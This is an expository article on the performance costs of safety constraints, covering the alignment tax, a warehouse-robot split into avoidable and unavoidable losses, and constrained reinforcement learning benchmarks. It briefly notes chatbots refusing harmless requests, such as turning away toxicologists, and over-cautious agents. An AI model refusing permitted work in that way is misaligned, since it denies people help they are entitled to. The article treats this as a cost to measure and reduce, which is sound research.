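# Avoidable and unavoidable performance costs of safety constraints

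## What a safety constraint costs, and how the cost can be split

A safety constraint is a requirement that a system must meet while it does its task. For example, a robot arm must slow down when a person comes near, and a chatbot must refuse to help someone poison another person. Constraints like these usually reduce performance. The arm finishes fewer parts in a shift, and the chatbot turns away some toxicologists as well as poisoners. Some of that loss may be unavoidable if the system is to be safe, and some may come from implementing the constraint badly. The question of how much is avoidable recurs in robotics, in research on language models, and in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit. Avoidable losses, such as those caused by bad braking software, should be fixed before anyone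 debates how much performance to give up for safety.

The *measured cost* of a constraint is the system's measured performance without the constraint minus its measured performance with it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) calculates this for language models by subtracting the score on a set of general tests after safety training from the score before it. The *unavoidable cost* is the part of the measured cost that no method could remove, given the required safety level and the available information and hardware. The rest is the *avoidable cost*.

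### The alignment tax

For AI models, the measured loss of performance is usually called the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. An aligned AI is one that tries to do what people want. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the term first appears in an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Christiano wanted a word for the competence one gives up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what one wants. In 2017 Yudkowsky had argued on the page *aligning adds time* that a careful project to build an advanced AI would need at least 50 per cent more time than a project that cut every corner, or two years more if that was less, even with the same ideas and computing power. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum, describes a range from "No Tax", where an aligned system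 performs as well as an unaligned one and so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one, to "Max Tax", where alignment destroys all performance.

In the 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separated three meanings the term had acquired. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are researchers' time, computing and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a sufficiently aligned model is ready, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant. Only the performance tax is a measured cost in the sense defined above.

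Leike prefers to state the performance tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs, when it answers, to match the old score, rather than as lost test points. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 per cent. (Leike writes 40, which counts the original answer as well.) Measuring the tax this way shows that more computing may recover a loss that is unavoidable on a fixed computing budget, which a difference in scores hides.

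### The frontier and the three parts

In an invented example, a robot carries parcels through a warehouse where people also work. Its owner will accept two near-misses per thousand hours, and at that level the best possible combination of rules and software would deliver 92 parcels an hour. Accepting ten near-misses per thousand hours would raise this to 97 parcels, while accepting only one per ten thousand hours would lower it to 80. These pairs of figures lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of best achievable combinations of safety and performance, where nobody can raise one without lowering the other.

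The robot in use delivers 60 parcels with two near-misses, so it sits well inside the frontier. Its owner could have more parcels delivered at the same risk, or the same number at lower risk. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for AI systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, applies the same picture to capability and alignment. Different stopping rules and constraint strengths give different points, and a point strictly inside the frontier is a poor choice whatever one's priorities. The framework also includes a ratio of capability gained to alignment lost, which is useful for comparing runs. However, a bad ratio can mean either that the frontier is steep or that the point is far inside a gentle one, and better engineering can close only the distance from the frontier.

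Without any constraint, the warehouse robot would carry 100 parcels an hour, so the measured cost is 40 parcels an hour. Suppose the present rule makes it stop whenever a person is within six metres. This rule is broader than the hazard, since a person who is walking away or standing behind a barrier is in no danger. Four figures are enough to divide the cost into avoidable and unavoidable parts.

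| Situation | Parcels an hour | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint (U) | 100 | |
| Best method under a rule fitted to the hazard (H) | 92 | 8 |
| Best method under the present rule (R) | 75 | 17 |
| Present method under the present rule (M) | 60 | 15 |

As a formula:

U − M = (U − H) + (H − R) + (R − M)

40 = 8 + 17 + 15

The 8 parcels are the unavoidable cost, because any safe rule would make the robot slow down for a person who may step into its path, and a slower robot carries fewer parcels. The 17 parcels are lost because the six-metre rule is stricter than the hazard requires, and even perfect software would have to obey it. The last 15 are lost because the software waits too long before it restarts and keeps choosing the busiest aisle, neither of which the rule requires. Improving the software without changing the rule would therefore raise the total to 75 parcels at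 most. The avoidable cost is the 17 and the 15 together, which is 32 parcels, or four fifths of the loss.

The gain of 17 parcels from the fitted rule assumes the best possible software. The present software might manage only 67 parcels under that rule, because it requires finer control. Changing the rule alone would then gain 7 parcels, and the shortfall of the method would grow from 15 to 25. The total avoidable cost is still 32 parcels, but how it divides between rule and method depends on which changes first.

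The closest published precedent for the split comes from research on fairness in automated decisions. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) define a frontier as the highest accuracy that any classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) could reach under given limits on the unequal treatment of groups, with unlimited data and computing power. If the limits are so loose that they have no effect, the frontier is the accuracy of the best possible classifier. They attribute the limit set by the frontier to the data, and the gap between the frontier and an actual classifier to its developers' choices. Their split has two parts because they take the fairness requirement as given and leave it to whoever chose the requirement to judge whether it is too broad.

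### Unavoidable, given what?

The loss of 8 parcels is unavoidable only for this robot, with these sensors, at this level of risk. If it had a camera with a view around the ends of the shelves, it would no longer have to slow down at every corner. Its total might then rise from 92 to 96, which would halve the unavoidable loss.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, have worked this out for real control problems. They start from the dispute over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone, and ask whether a given set of sensors limits performance regardless of the software. In one of their simulations, a robot tries to stay under a falling ball. An ordinary controller with a perfect sensor scored higher than the limit they had calculated for every possible controller with a noisy sensor. The difference is unavoidable if the robot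 has to use the noisy sensor, but a buyer who can still choose the sensor can avoid it.

Data matter in the same way for classifiers. Wang and colleagues found that when records are missing more often for some groups than for others, the limit gets worse and methods for improving fairness become much less effective. The remedy is then to collect the missing records rather than develop a new algorithm.

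Chatbots often lack information about the user. A question about how a nerve agent acts on the body is a *dual-use request* because the answer could help a physician or an attacker. A system that cannot tell them apart must give up either some useful answers or some safety. Its designers may add a *safety margin*, which means blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. If the system has no information about its users, a rule that fits the hazard will include some margin of this kind. If the system could check that the person asking works in a hospital, the same margin would be partly unnecessary.

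The level of safety demanded is the last thing to hold fixed, because changing it can change the result drastically. An owner who tolerates no risk must keep the robot parked, at an unavoidable cost of 100 parcels. If the six-metre rule had brought near-misses well below the permitted two, an owner might reasonably want to keep the extra safety. That would be a stricter demand, so part of the 17 parcels would move into the unavoidable cost.

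### Evidence that separates the parts

An experiment can measure the 100 and the 60, but not the 92 or the 75, because those depend on what every possible method could achieve. Researchers have to estimate them by finding upper and lower bounds.

One success is enough to set a lower bound on the avoidable loss. If an engineer writes software that carries 70 parcels with the same two near-misses, at least 10 of the 40 lost parcels were avoidable, whatever anyone argues about the nature of the trade-off. If the new software still obeys the six-metre rule, those 10 parcels belong to the shortfall of the method. If the engineer changed the rule as well, someone has to run the new software under the old rule to find how much of the gain came from each change. The gain must also be larger than chance would produce, and AI research is often careless about checking this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak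 and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard tests). Only 16 per cent of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

A success leaves open how much more there is to gain. For that one needs a limit from above. Majumdar and colleagues calculate theirs from two quantities. One is the best average reward, *q*, that the robot could earn blind, by running through a fixed series of actions. The other is the amount of information, *I*, that the sensor gives about the state of the world. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, one version of their ceiling is the largest *p* for which

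p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left side grows as *p* moves away from *q*, so a sensor that carries little information can improve the robot's performance only a little over what it could do blind. Suppose a blind robot gets past some obstacles half the time (q = 0.5) and the sensor supplies 0.1 nats of information, about a seventh of a bit. The robot's success rate then cannot exceed about 0.72, even with a bigger neural network or a longer training run. For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the bound backwards from the last step to the first.

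They tested how tight such ceilings are on a small puzzle in which a robot must reach a goal without falling into lava. Even when the sensor reports positions purely at random, the robot can reach the goal from any starting point by going left, right, right, which earns 3.425 on average over five steps. The calculated ceiling is 3.5, so the best possible policy earns between 3.425 and 3.5.

Other limits come from proofs about a particular task. Majumdar and colleagues review earlier work showing that a robot moving through a forest of randomly placed obstacles has a critical speed, above which no endless collision-free path exists. For language models, *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives a frontier from the angle between two subspaces of a network's internal representations. All such results are only as accurate as their assumptions about the world. For example, if the real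 sensor is less noisy than the assumed one, the real ceiling is higher.

An achieved result and a calculated upper limit together divide the measured cost into avoidable, unavoidable and undecided parts. If the engineer has reached 70 parcels, and a calculation rules out more than 95 at the required level of safety, then at least 10 of the 40 lost parcels were avoidable and at least 5 are unavoidable. The other 25 are undecided and should be reported that way.

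Repeated failure to reduce the undecided part of the cost is only weak evidence that it is unavoidable, because the people who fail tend to share a simulator, a rule or a training recipe, and the fault may lie in what they share. In research on fairness, Wang and colleagues cite a survey that found nearly 400 algorithms for making classifiers fairer. A plateau among those algorithms would have proved little by itself. Wang and colleagues concluded that new algorithms had little left to gain on two heavily used datasets only after they had estimated the frontier and found the best existing algorithms already close to it.

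### Errors in the measurement

The most common way to make a cost look avoidable is to accept less safety. If a new controller carries 75 parcels with ten near-misses per thousand hours, that doesn't show what is possible with only two. The opposite mistake is to count violations of the old rule as harm. A controller that passes within four metres of a person walking away breaks the six-metre rule every time but endangers nobody. A test that scored compliance with the old rule would fail every narrower rule in advance. Ulurmak and Kurban want studies of defences against misuse of language models to report together the harmful answers, usefulness on harmless requests, refusals of harmless requests, the number of attempts the attacker had, the extra computing and the exact model version. They think the existing evidence is a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, but not to assume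 that a loss is unavoidable.

Comparing different base systems also mixes the cost of a safety constraint with the effects of other differences between the systems. Leike points out that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which gained wider adoption. But the products also differed in several other respects, as Leike notes, so their popularity can't be used to measure the cost of the safety measures.

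The measured performance loss can also depend on how the test is run. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested the same models with and without a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. The prompt slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but changing the question format shifted scores by far more. If the format had changed along with the prompt, the difference in scores would have mostly reflected formatting. For similar reasons, Ulurmak and Kurban decline to compare figures across papers when the test procedures differ in ways that change what the figures measure.

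Sometimes the measured cost is negative. On two tests of writing Python code, Askell and colleagues found that the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The 2024 post *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes LessWrong's description of "No Tax" as the best case and argues that a negative tax is plausible. Strictly, a constraint cannot raise the best achievable score, because an unconstrained system could always behave exactly as the constrained one does. But the measured cost can be negative if the constraint comes with something useful that the baseline lacked, such as extra training or a hint about what the user wants.

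A negative cost is therefore a sign that the baseline was not at its best, but a weak baseline distorts the measurement even when the total cost is positive. If the warehouse robot's unconstrained software were badly tuned and the robot carried only 85 parcels, the measured cost would fall from 40 to 25. The part due to the hazard would be minus 7, although the people in the aisles would be in just as much danger.

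## Simulated robots that must avoid hazards

In a simulator, researchers can count every reward and collision, run an agent thousands of times without hurting anyone, and switch off the safety constraint to measure how much it reduces performance. The simulator's rules also define the hazard. In the terms of the warehouse example, the present rule is therefore already the rule fitted to the hazard, so any avoidable loss must come from the method.

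The standard setting is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives two numbers: a reward for progress on the task and a cost signal for anything unsafe. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. If J_r(π) is the total reward in an average episode, J_c(π) the total cost signal and d the limit, the problem is to

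maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Most versions also discount later steps, so that they count for less. The cost signal adds up to roughly the number of violations in an episode. Because the limit applies to the average over episodes, a policy may exceed it in some episodes as long as the average stays within it.

### The penalty weight and why it oscillates

The *Lagrangian method* turns the constraint into a penalty with a weight λ:

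L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The agent first runs its present policy for a batch of episodes and records both totals. It then adjusts the policy to raise L while treating λ as fixed, so that each violation counts like the loss of λ units of reward. Finally it updates the weight, with a small step size η, and starts again:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

The weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, but never drops below zero. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot arms, uses a limit of 0.2 on the predicted risk of contact and a step size of 0.05. The weight therefore rises by 0.015 if the predicted risk averages 0.5 in a batch, and falls by 0.005 if it averages 0.1. Safe RLHF, a method for training chatbots, adjusts its weight in the same way.

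This update adjusts the weight too late. The weight keeps rising as long as violations exceed the limit, so it peaks just as the agent first complies. The agent then faces the heaviest penalty although its behaviour is now acceptable, and it keeps becoming more cautious. Violations drop well below the limit, and the reward drops with them. The weight then falls gradually until the agent breaks the limit again. Calculating the best weight exactly after each batch would not fix this. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed policy, the best weight is zero whenever the policy is below the limit and the maximum allowed whenever it is above.

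### What the early methods lost

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, in 2019. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it. In the Goal tasks a robot moves to a series of target positions, in Push it pushes a box to them, and in Button it must touch whichever button is lit. Depending on the task, it must also avoid marked danger zones, pillars, fragile vases or moving objects called gremlins. The robots range from Point, which only turns and drives on a flat surface, to the four-legged Doggo. The usual limit is 25 violations per episode.

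Ji and colleagues compared eight constrained algorithms with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used learning algorithm that ignores the cost signal. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the penalty weight to PPO, earned on average about 36 per cent of PPO's reward over 20 navigation tasks and still exceeded the limit on six. Five of the tasks illustrate how much the results varied, with rewards given as percentages of PPO's reward and violations as multiples of the limit.

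| Task | PPO, violations | PPO-Lagrangian, reward | PPO-Lagrangian, violations | Best reward within the limit, any of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.93 | 47% | 1.50 | 72% |
| CarGoal1 | 2.38 | 43% | 0.39 | 55% |
| PointButton1 | 6.06 | 22% | 1.32 | 0% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2.28 | 5% | 0.00 | 30% |
| PointPush1 | 2.31 | 98% | 1.33 | 530% |

The limit itself can't account for much of this loss. On DoggoGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian lost 95 per cent of the reward and used none of its allowance of violations, while another method earned six times as much reward with half the allowance. The loss also depended on how the method was programmed. Ji and colleagues compared three published implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian, a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian, on PointGoal1. All three stayed within the limit, but they kept 72, 65 and 33 per cent of PPO's reward. These averages come from only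 a few training runs, so the difference between 72 and 65 may be chance, but 33 is far below both.

In the last row of the table, a constrained method got more than five times as much reward as PPO on PointPush1, so PPO was far from its best there. The percentages may therefore understate the loss.

### Is the penalty the wrong tool?

One possible explanation for these losses is that no penalty weight leads to the best policy within the limit, however well the agent learns. Santiago Paternain and colleagues ruled this out, under certain assumptions, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). They compared two quantities:

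P\* = the highest J_r(π) among policies with J_c(π) ≤ d

D\* = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of the maximum over π of L(π, λ)

P\* is the best reward within the limit, and D\* is the value of the penalised problem at the best weight. D\* is never smaller than P\*, and the difference between them is the *duality gap*. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero here, although it is positive in many optimisation problems.

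A small invented example shows why. Suppose an agent can follow a cautious policy that earns 10 with no violations or a risky one that earns 30 with 50 violations, and the limit is 25. If it tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them, it averages a reward of 20 and exactly 25 violations. In a Markov decision process, a single randomised policy can produce the same averages. Mixing policies this way removes any dents in the frontier between reward and violations, so that every point on the frontier has a suitable weight. Here the weight is 0.4, which gives both policies an L of 20, equal to the best reward within the limit. This tie suggests another reason for the oscillation, because a slight change in the weight can switch the agent from one policy to the other.

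The proof assumes that rewards and cost signals are bounded, that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, and that the agent can adopt any policy. A neural network can represent only some policies, but Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap then grows at most in proportion to the network's approximation error. Even when the theorem holds, the best policy within the limit may earn far less than the best policy without it. The theorem suggests that the rest of the loss comes from the agent's estimates, the movement of the weight, and what the agent tries while it learns.

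Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, describe a performance loss that arises during learning. Their agent had to cross a small island, drawn as a grid, without stepping into the water. After heavy penalties early in training, it shuttled between two or three cells near the start and often failed to reach the goal. When they also told the agent how far each cell was from the nearest water, the same algorithm learned to reach the goal. The agent had seen a picture of the whole grid from the beginning, so it already had the information needed to work out those distances. Its excessive caution was therefore an avoidable failure of learning.

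### Steadier weights

In 2020 Adam Stooke and colleagues proposed to set the weight by PID control, a technique that engineers use to hold a temperature or a speed steady. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P (J_c − d) + K_I I + K_D D)

I is a running total of past excesses over the limit, D is the latest rise in violations (zero if they fell), and the three K's are constants the designer tunes. The ordinary Lagrangian update uses only the middle term. The first term adds to the penalty while violations are too high and drops to zero once the agent complies, which damps the swings. The last term increases the penalty when violations are rising, even before they reach the limit.

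The best evidence for this change comes from *HASARD*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025). It has six tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the agent sees only a first-person view. In Precipice Plunge, it must get to the bottom of a cave without hurting itself in a fall. In Detonator's Dilemma, it must blow up barrels without harming itself or bystanders. PPO with a PID weight got more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in all 18 settings and had fewer violations in 16 of them. The learning algorithm, the limits and the amount of training were the same, so the gain must come from how the weight was adjusted. The PID version exceeded the limit in half of the settings, but never by more than 5 per cent. Tomilin and colleagues found that it outperformed the other methods most often.

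On the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, even a penalty with a constant weight kept violations below the limit of 50 with little loss of reward. PPO without any constraint earned a reward of 243 with 476 violations, PPO-Lagrangian earned 147 with 45, and the constant penalty earned 238 with fewer than one. Nearly all of PPO-Lagrangian's loss of reward on that level was therefore avoidable. But on the two harder levels of Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and must avoid poison, the constant penalty left the agent with practically no reward.

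On the 20 navigation tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues found that a PID method kept on average about 30 per cent of PPO's reward, slightly less than PPO-Lagrangian. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) change the learning step instead of the penalty weight. They calculate each policy update from a slightly worse version of the current policy, which gives rare unsafe actions more influence. Adding this step to several existing methods, including a PID one, improved safety, reward or both on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They kept the original methods' settings but tuned two new ones, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

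The method of Yu and colleagues, called SDLA, solves a small optimisation problem after each batch to find the next weight, so it needs no step size. The penalty switches on when

c + m > d

where c is the average number of violations and m is a second average in which high-reward episodes count for more. If every episode had the same number of violations, the penalty would begin at half the limit. It begins earlier if the best-rewarded episodes are also the dangerous ones. On HASARD, SDLA was the only method that stayed within the limit in all 18 settings, and in each of them it earned the most among the methods that did.

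On the easiest level of Armament Burden, SDLA earned a reward of 19.5, while unconstrained PPO earned only 9.7. The agent in this task collects weapons, and carrying too many counts as a violation and also slows it down. The penalty thus led the agent to a better strategy that PPO had not found. The measured performance cost is negative here because the baseline was weak.

SDLA also earned more than a human baseline in six of the 18 settings, with fewer violations in four of them. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, the human players earned 18.6 with 43 violations, compared with 13 violations for SDLA. Some of the other margins are very small (243.3 against 243.1 on Precipice Plunge), and the human averages come from only ten episodes per setting.

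In the remaining twelve settings the human players earned more, which helps separate avoidable from unavoidable performance loss. On the hardest level of Detonator's Dilemma, where the limit is 5 violations, PPO earned 49.4 points with 23.7 violations, SDLA earned 20.8 with 3.9, and the human players earned 37.1 with 4.1. SDLA earned 28.6 points less than PPO. The human players stayed within the limit and earned 16.3 points more than SDLA, so more than half of SDLA's loss looks avoidable.

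### Planning inside a world model

The methods above change how the agent weighs violations or learns from them. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduces an algorithm of the same name that also improves the agent's predictions of violations. The algorithm extends DreamerV3, which learns a *world model*, a simulator inside the agent that predicts the results of its actions. SafeDreamer's world model compresses each camera image into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and the cost signal.

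The agent can use these predictions in two ways. In online planning, it simulates 500 sequences of 15 actions before it moves. If enough of them are predicted to be safe, it keeps those with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it keeps the least dangerous ones. It repeats this six times, generating new sequences close to the ones it kept, then carries out the first action of the resulting plan. In background planning, the agent trains on simulated sequences with a Lagrangian penalty, and after training it acts without planning.

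Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 violations per episode instead of the usual 25. They avoided a limit of zero because small errors in the predicted cost signal would have made every plan look unsafe. The background version compares with DreamerV3 as follows.

| Task | DreamerV3, reward | SafeDreamer, reward | DreamerV3, violations | SafeDreamer, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | baseline | about equal | not constrained | almost none |
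| PointPush1 | baseline | about equal | not constrained | almost none |
| Car-Racing | 775.1 | 763.1 | 580.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 0.43 |

In Car-Racing, where every step with a skidding wheel counts as a violation, the car stopped nearly all its skidding and lost 1.5 per cent of the reward. In FormulaOne, where the car must avoid barriers and fences, the loss was still 21 per cent. It is unclear how much of that loss is avoidable, because nobody has calculated the highest reward a car can earn without hitting the obstacles. Driving clear of the barriers may take longer, but a better world model might recover part of the lost reward.

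DreamerV3 is the right baseline because SafeDreamer is DreamerV3 with a cost signal and a constraint added. PPO learns by trial and error alone, without a world model, so a comparison with it would mix the reward lost to the constraint with the reward gained from the world model. SafeDreamer might then appear to lose nothing only because it learns better. PPO's poor result on PointPush1 shows how large that error could be. Comparing SafeDreamer with the older percentages from Safety-Gymnasium would also be misleading, since Huang and colleagues gave their agents both a front and a rear camera view. DreamerV3 isn't the best possible unconstrained agent, so matching its reward doesn't prove that the unavoidable cost is zero.

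Huang and colleagues ran two further experiments that bear on where the loss came from. When they stopped training the world model to reconstruct what the camera saw, violations no longer fell, which supports the idea that poor prediction had been a large part of the problem. When they tightened the limit on PointGoal1, violations came closer to zero but the reward tended to fall. Eliminating the last few violations may therefore require giving up some reward, although the result shows only how SafeDreamer responds to a tighter limit.

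The two versions of SafeDreamer, one using background planning and the other online planning, did better on different tasks. In PointPush1, the best strategy is for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box and push. Background planning found this strategy, but online planning had difficulty finding it. On PointButton1, where the obstacles move, online planning got more reward. Testing only one version would have made the performance lost to the safety constraint look larger than necessary on one of the two tasks.

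### The price in computation and data

Some of these gains took little extra computation. When Yu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run under a speed limit, a training run took 3.28 hours on one graphics processor with SDLA and 3.23 with PPO-Lagrangian. Tomilin and colleagues improved the PID method just by changing the order of training. They trained one agent for 300 million steps on the hardest level of Remedy Rush, and a second agent for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn. On the hardest level, the second agent scored 18.8 and the first scored 6.7, and both stayed within the limit.

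World models require more computing. Before each decision, SafeDreamer's online planner predicts 500 sequences of 15 steps six times, for a total of 45,000 steps. Huang and colleagues developed the background version partly because some robots can't wait that long. The background version moves the work into training, which they ran on a single graphics card per agent, but each new task needs its own training run.

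In return, a world model can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. Huang and colleagues compared their agents on the camera tasks after 2 million steps, while the main HASARD runs took 500 million. That many steps take only about two hours in a fast game engine, but they amount to more than five months of play at the game's normal speed. A physical robot could hardly collect that much. The experience also has to include accidents, because a world model learns to predict collisions from examples of them. For each group of four robot-arm tasks, *SafeDojo* used 1,500 recorded attempts from simulation, half of which contained a collision.

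## Speed caps and learning without violations

In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, an agent can often steer around a hazard and still reach its target, so a better algorithm can recover part of the lost reward. In the benchmark's six velocity tasks, the conflict is direct because a simulated robot earns reward mainly by moving fast, and the constraint limits its speed. Uncertainty causes a different loss, because an agent that must be sure of obeying a constraint needs more data than one that may break it slightly. With a fixed amount of data, the stricter agent earns less reward.

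### What a speed cap takes away

The six robots are a four-legged ant, a two-legged half cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a walker, a humanoid and a swimmer. Ji and colleagues count one violation for every time step in which a robot exceeds its cap, and keep the usual limit of 25 violations per episode. According to *Safe Velocity*, a page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, the designers trained each robot with unconstrained PPO for a million steps and set its cap at half the highest speed it reached.

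These figures are enough to calculate a ceiling. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and the reward is exactly proportional to speed. The best a robot can do is to spend its 25 violations at top speed and the other 975 steps at the cap:

(975 × 0.5 + 25 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.5125

It can therefore earn at most about 51 per cent of the reward for running at top speed throughout. The true maximum is lower, because a robot needs time to speed up and slow down.

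Over the six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98 per cent fewer violations than PPO and earned 45 per cent less reward. This loss is slightly smaller than the calculated 49 per cent, mainly because some robots also earn reward for things other than speed. According to the documentation of Gym, a library of standard simulated tasks, the ant gets one point for every step it survives. TorchWM's *MuJoCo*, a guide to a related software package, lists five points a step for a humanoid that stays upright, and 1.25 points per unit of speed. The half cheetah and the swimmer get no bonus for surviving or staying upright.

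The ceilings in the next table include these bonuses but not the simulator's deductions for effort. They assume that each robot can run at twice its cap during the 25 permitted violations.

| Robot | PPO | Ceiling under the cap | PPO-Lagrangian | Best of the eight methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 7,014 | 3,290 | 3,025 | 3,337 |
| Ant | 5,900 | 3,688 | 3,222 | 3,297 |
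| Humanoid | 9,118 | 6,813 | 6,587 | 6,621 |
| Swimmer | 121 | 234 | 68 | 109 |

For the first three robots, the cap accounts for 83 to 93 per cent of what PPO-Lagrangian lost. Ji and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms differed little in reward on the velocity tasks. This similarity is informative because the scores cluster just below a limit that follows from the rules.

One score is higher than the listed speed cap should allow. The PID method earned 3,337 with the half cheetah while breaking the cap only about once per episode, but a cap of 3.21 would have limited it to about 3,214. The cap in those runs was probably a few per cent higher than the listed one. The designers have changed the caps at least once, so the reward ceilings calculated from them are only approximate.

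The swimmer shows that a speed cap doesn't always cause an unavoidable loss. PPO earned 121 points in 1,000 steps, which implies an average speed of about 0.12, roughly half the cap of 0.23. It still broke the cap 171 times per episode, so its speed must have fluctuated a lot. A smoother stroke could keep the same average with fewer violations. The PID method kept 90 per cent of PPO's reward and stayed within the limit, whereas PPO-Lagrangian kept 56 per cent and slightly exceeded it. At least 41 of the 53 points that PPO-Lagrangian lost were therefore avoidable. With the hopper, three other methods earned about 1,710 points against PPO-Lagrangian's 1,348, again with fewer violations.

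Choosing the best method within the limit for each robot reduces the average loss over the six tasks from 45 to 35 per cent. Most of the improvement comes from the swimmer and the hopper. Some of it may be luck, since the best of eight noisy scores tends to overstate how well that method performs.

The percentage loss in total reward can also understate how much speed a robot gave up. With PPO-Lagrangian, the humanoid lost only 28 per cent of its total reward, but 5,000 of its points were for staying upright. It lost about 61 per cent of its points for speed. If the designers had awarded ten points a step for staying upright, the percentage loss in total reward would be smaller, although the robot would be running no faster.

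The size of the unavoidable loss depends on where the designers put the cap. With a cap at 80 per cent of top speed, the same calculation would let a robot keep about 80 per cent of its speed reward. The designers set the cap at half PPO's top speed because that is a convenient way to create a conflict, not because they estimated the speed at which a robot becomes dangerous. Between two versions of the benchmark, the hopper's cap doubled and the humanoid's fell by 40 per cent.

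Researchers still test new algorithms on these tasks. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) describes the same 50 per cent rule, and *SGPC* (2026) uses the same caps for the ant, the half cheetah and the hopper. With the half cheetah, a new method can hardly earn more reward than the 2023 methods did, but it may still learn faster or break the cap less often during training.

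### The data needed to guarantee a safe policy

Ordinary learning algorithms estimate how dangerous a policy is from a limited number of trials, so the estimate is never exact. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) works out how much data is needed to deal with this error in constrained Markov decision processes (MDPs). The agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The agent samples every state-action pair the same number of times, estimates the probabilities from those samples, and then finds a policy with the Lagrangian method.

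Their constraint sets a minimum for a safety score, so higher is safer. A policy is good enough if its reward is within ε of the best reward that any policy can earn under the constraint. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy may also fall short of the required safety score by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility* it may not fall short at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

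relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. The *Slater constant* ζ (zeta) is the amount by which the safest possible policy exceeds the required safety score.

An agent without any constraint needs as many samples as the relaxed formula gives, so a constraint that allows small violations in the final policy adds almost nothing. Demanding none multiplies the number by 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². Take a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99. Rewards and safety scores are between 0 and 1 per step, so their discounted totals can't exceed 100. For an error ε of 5, the formulas give:

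| Requirement | Room ζ | Samples, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, or relaxed | any | 16 million |
| Strict | 10 | 1.6 billion |
| Strict | 1 | 160 billion |

The extra factor comes from the margin the agent must leave. If it aimed exactly at the required score, an error in its estimates could leave the final policy below that score, so it aims slightly higher. It can gain a margin by sometimes following the safest policy instead of the best one, as in the earlier coin-toss example. To gain a margin of Δ, it must follow the safest policy a fraction Δ/ζ of the time, which may reduce its reward by up to Δ/ζ times the largest possible reward, 1/(1 − γ).

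In the example with ζ = 10, an agent that keeps a margin of 0.5 could lose up to 5 points, the most it is allowed to lose. It therefore has to estimate safety to within about 0.5, while an agent under the relaxed requirement can be wrong by about 5. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so estimating safety ten times as precisely requires a hundred times as much data.

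Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for the strict case. They constructed a family of nearly identical problems and showed that no algorithm can tell them apart with fewer samples. Some of the extra data that strict safety requires is therefore unavoidable, at least in the worst case, though a particular robot may face an easier problem. A shortage of data can also lower the reward. With only 16 million samples and ζ = 10, the strict formula gives an error of 50, half of the largest possible reward, instead of 5.

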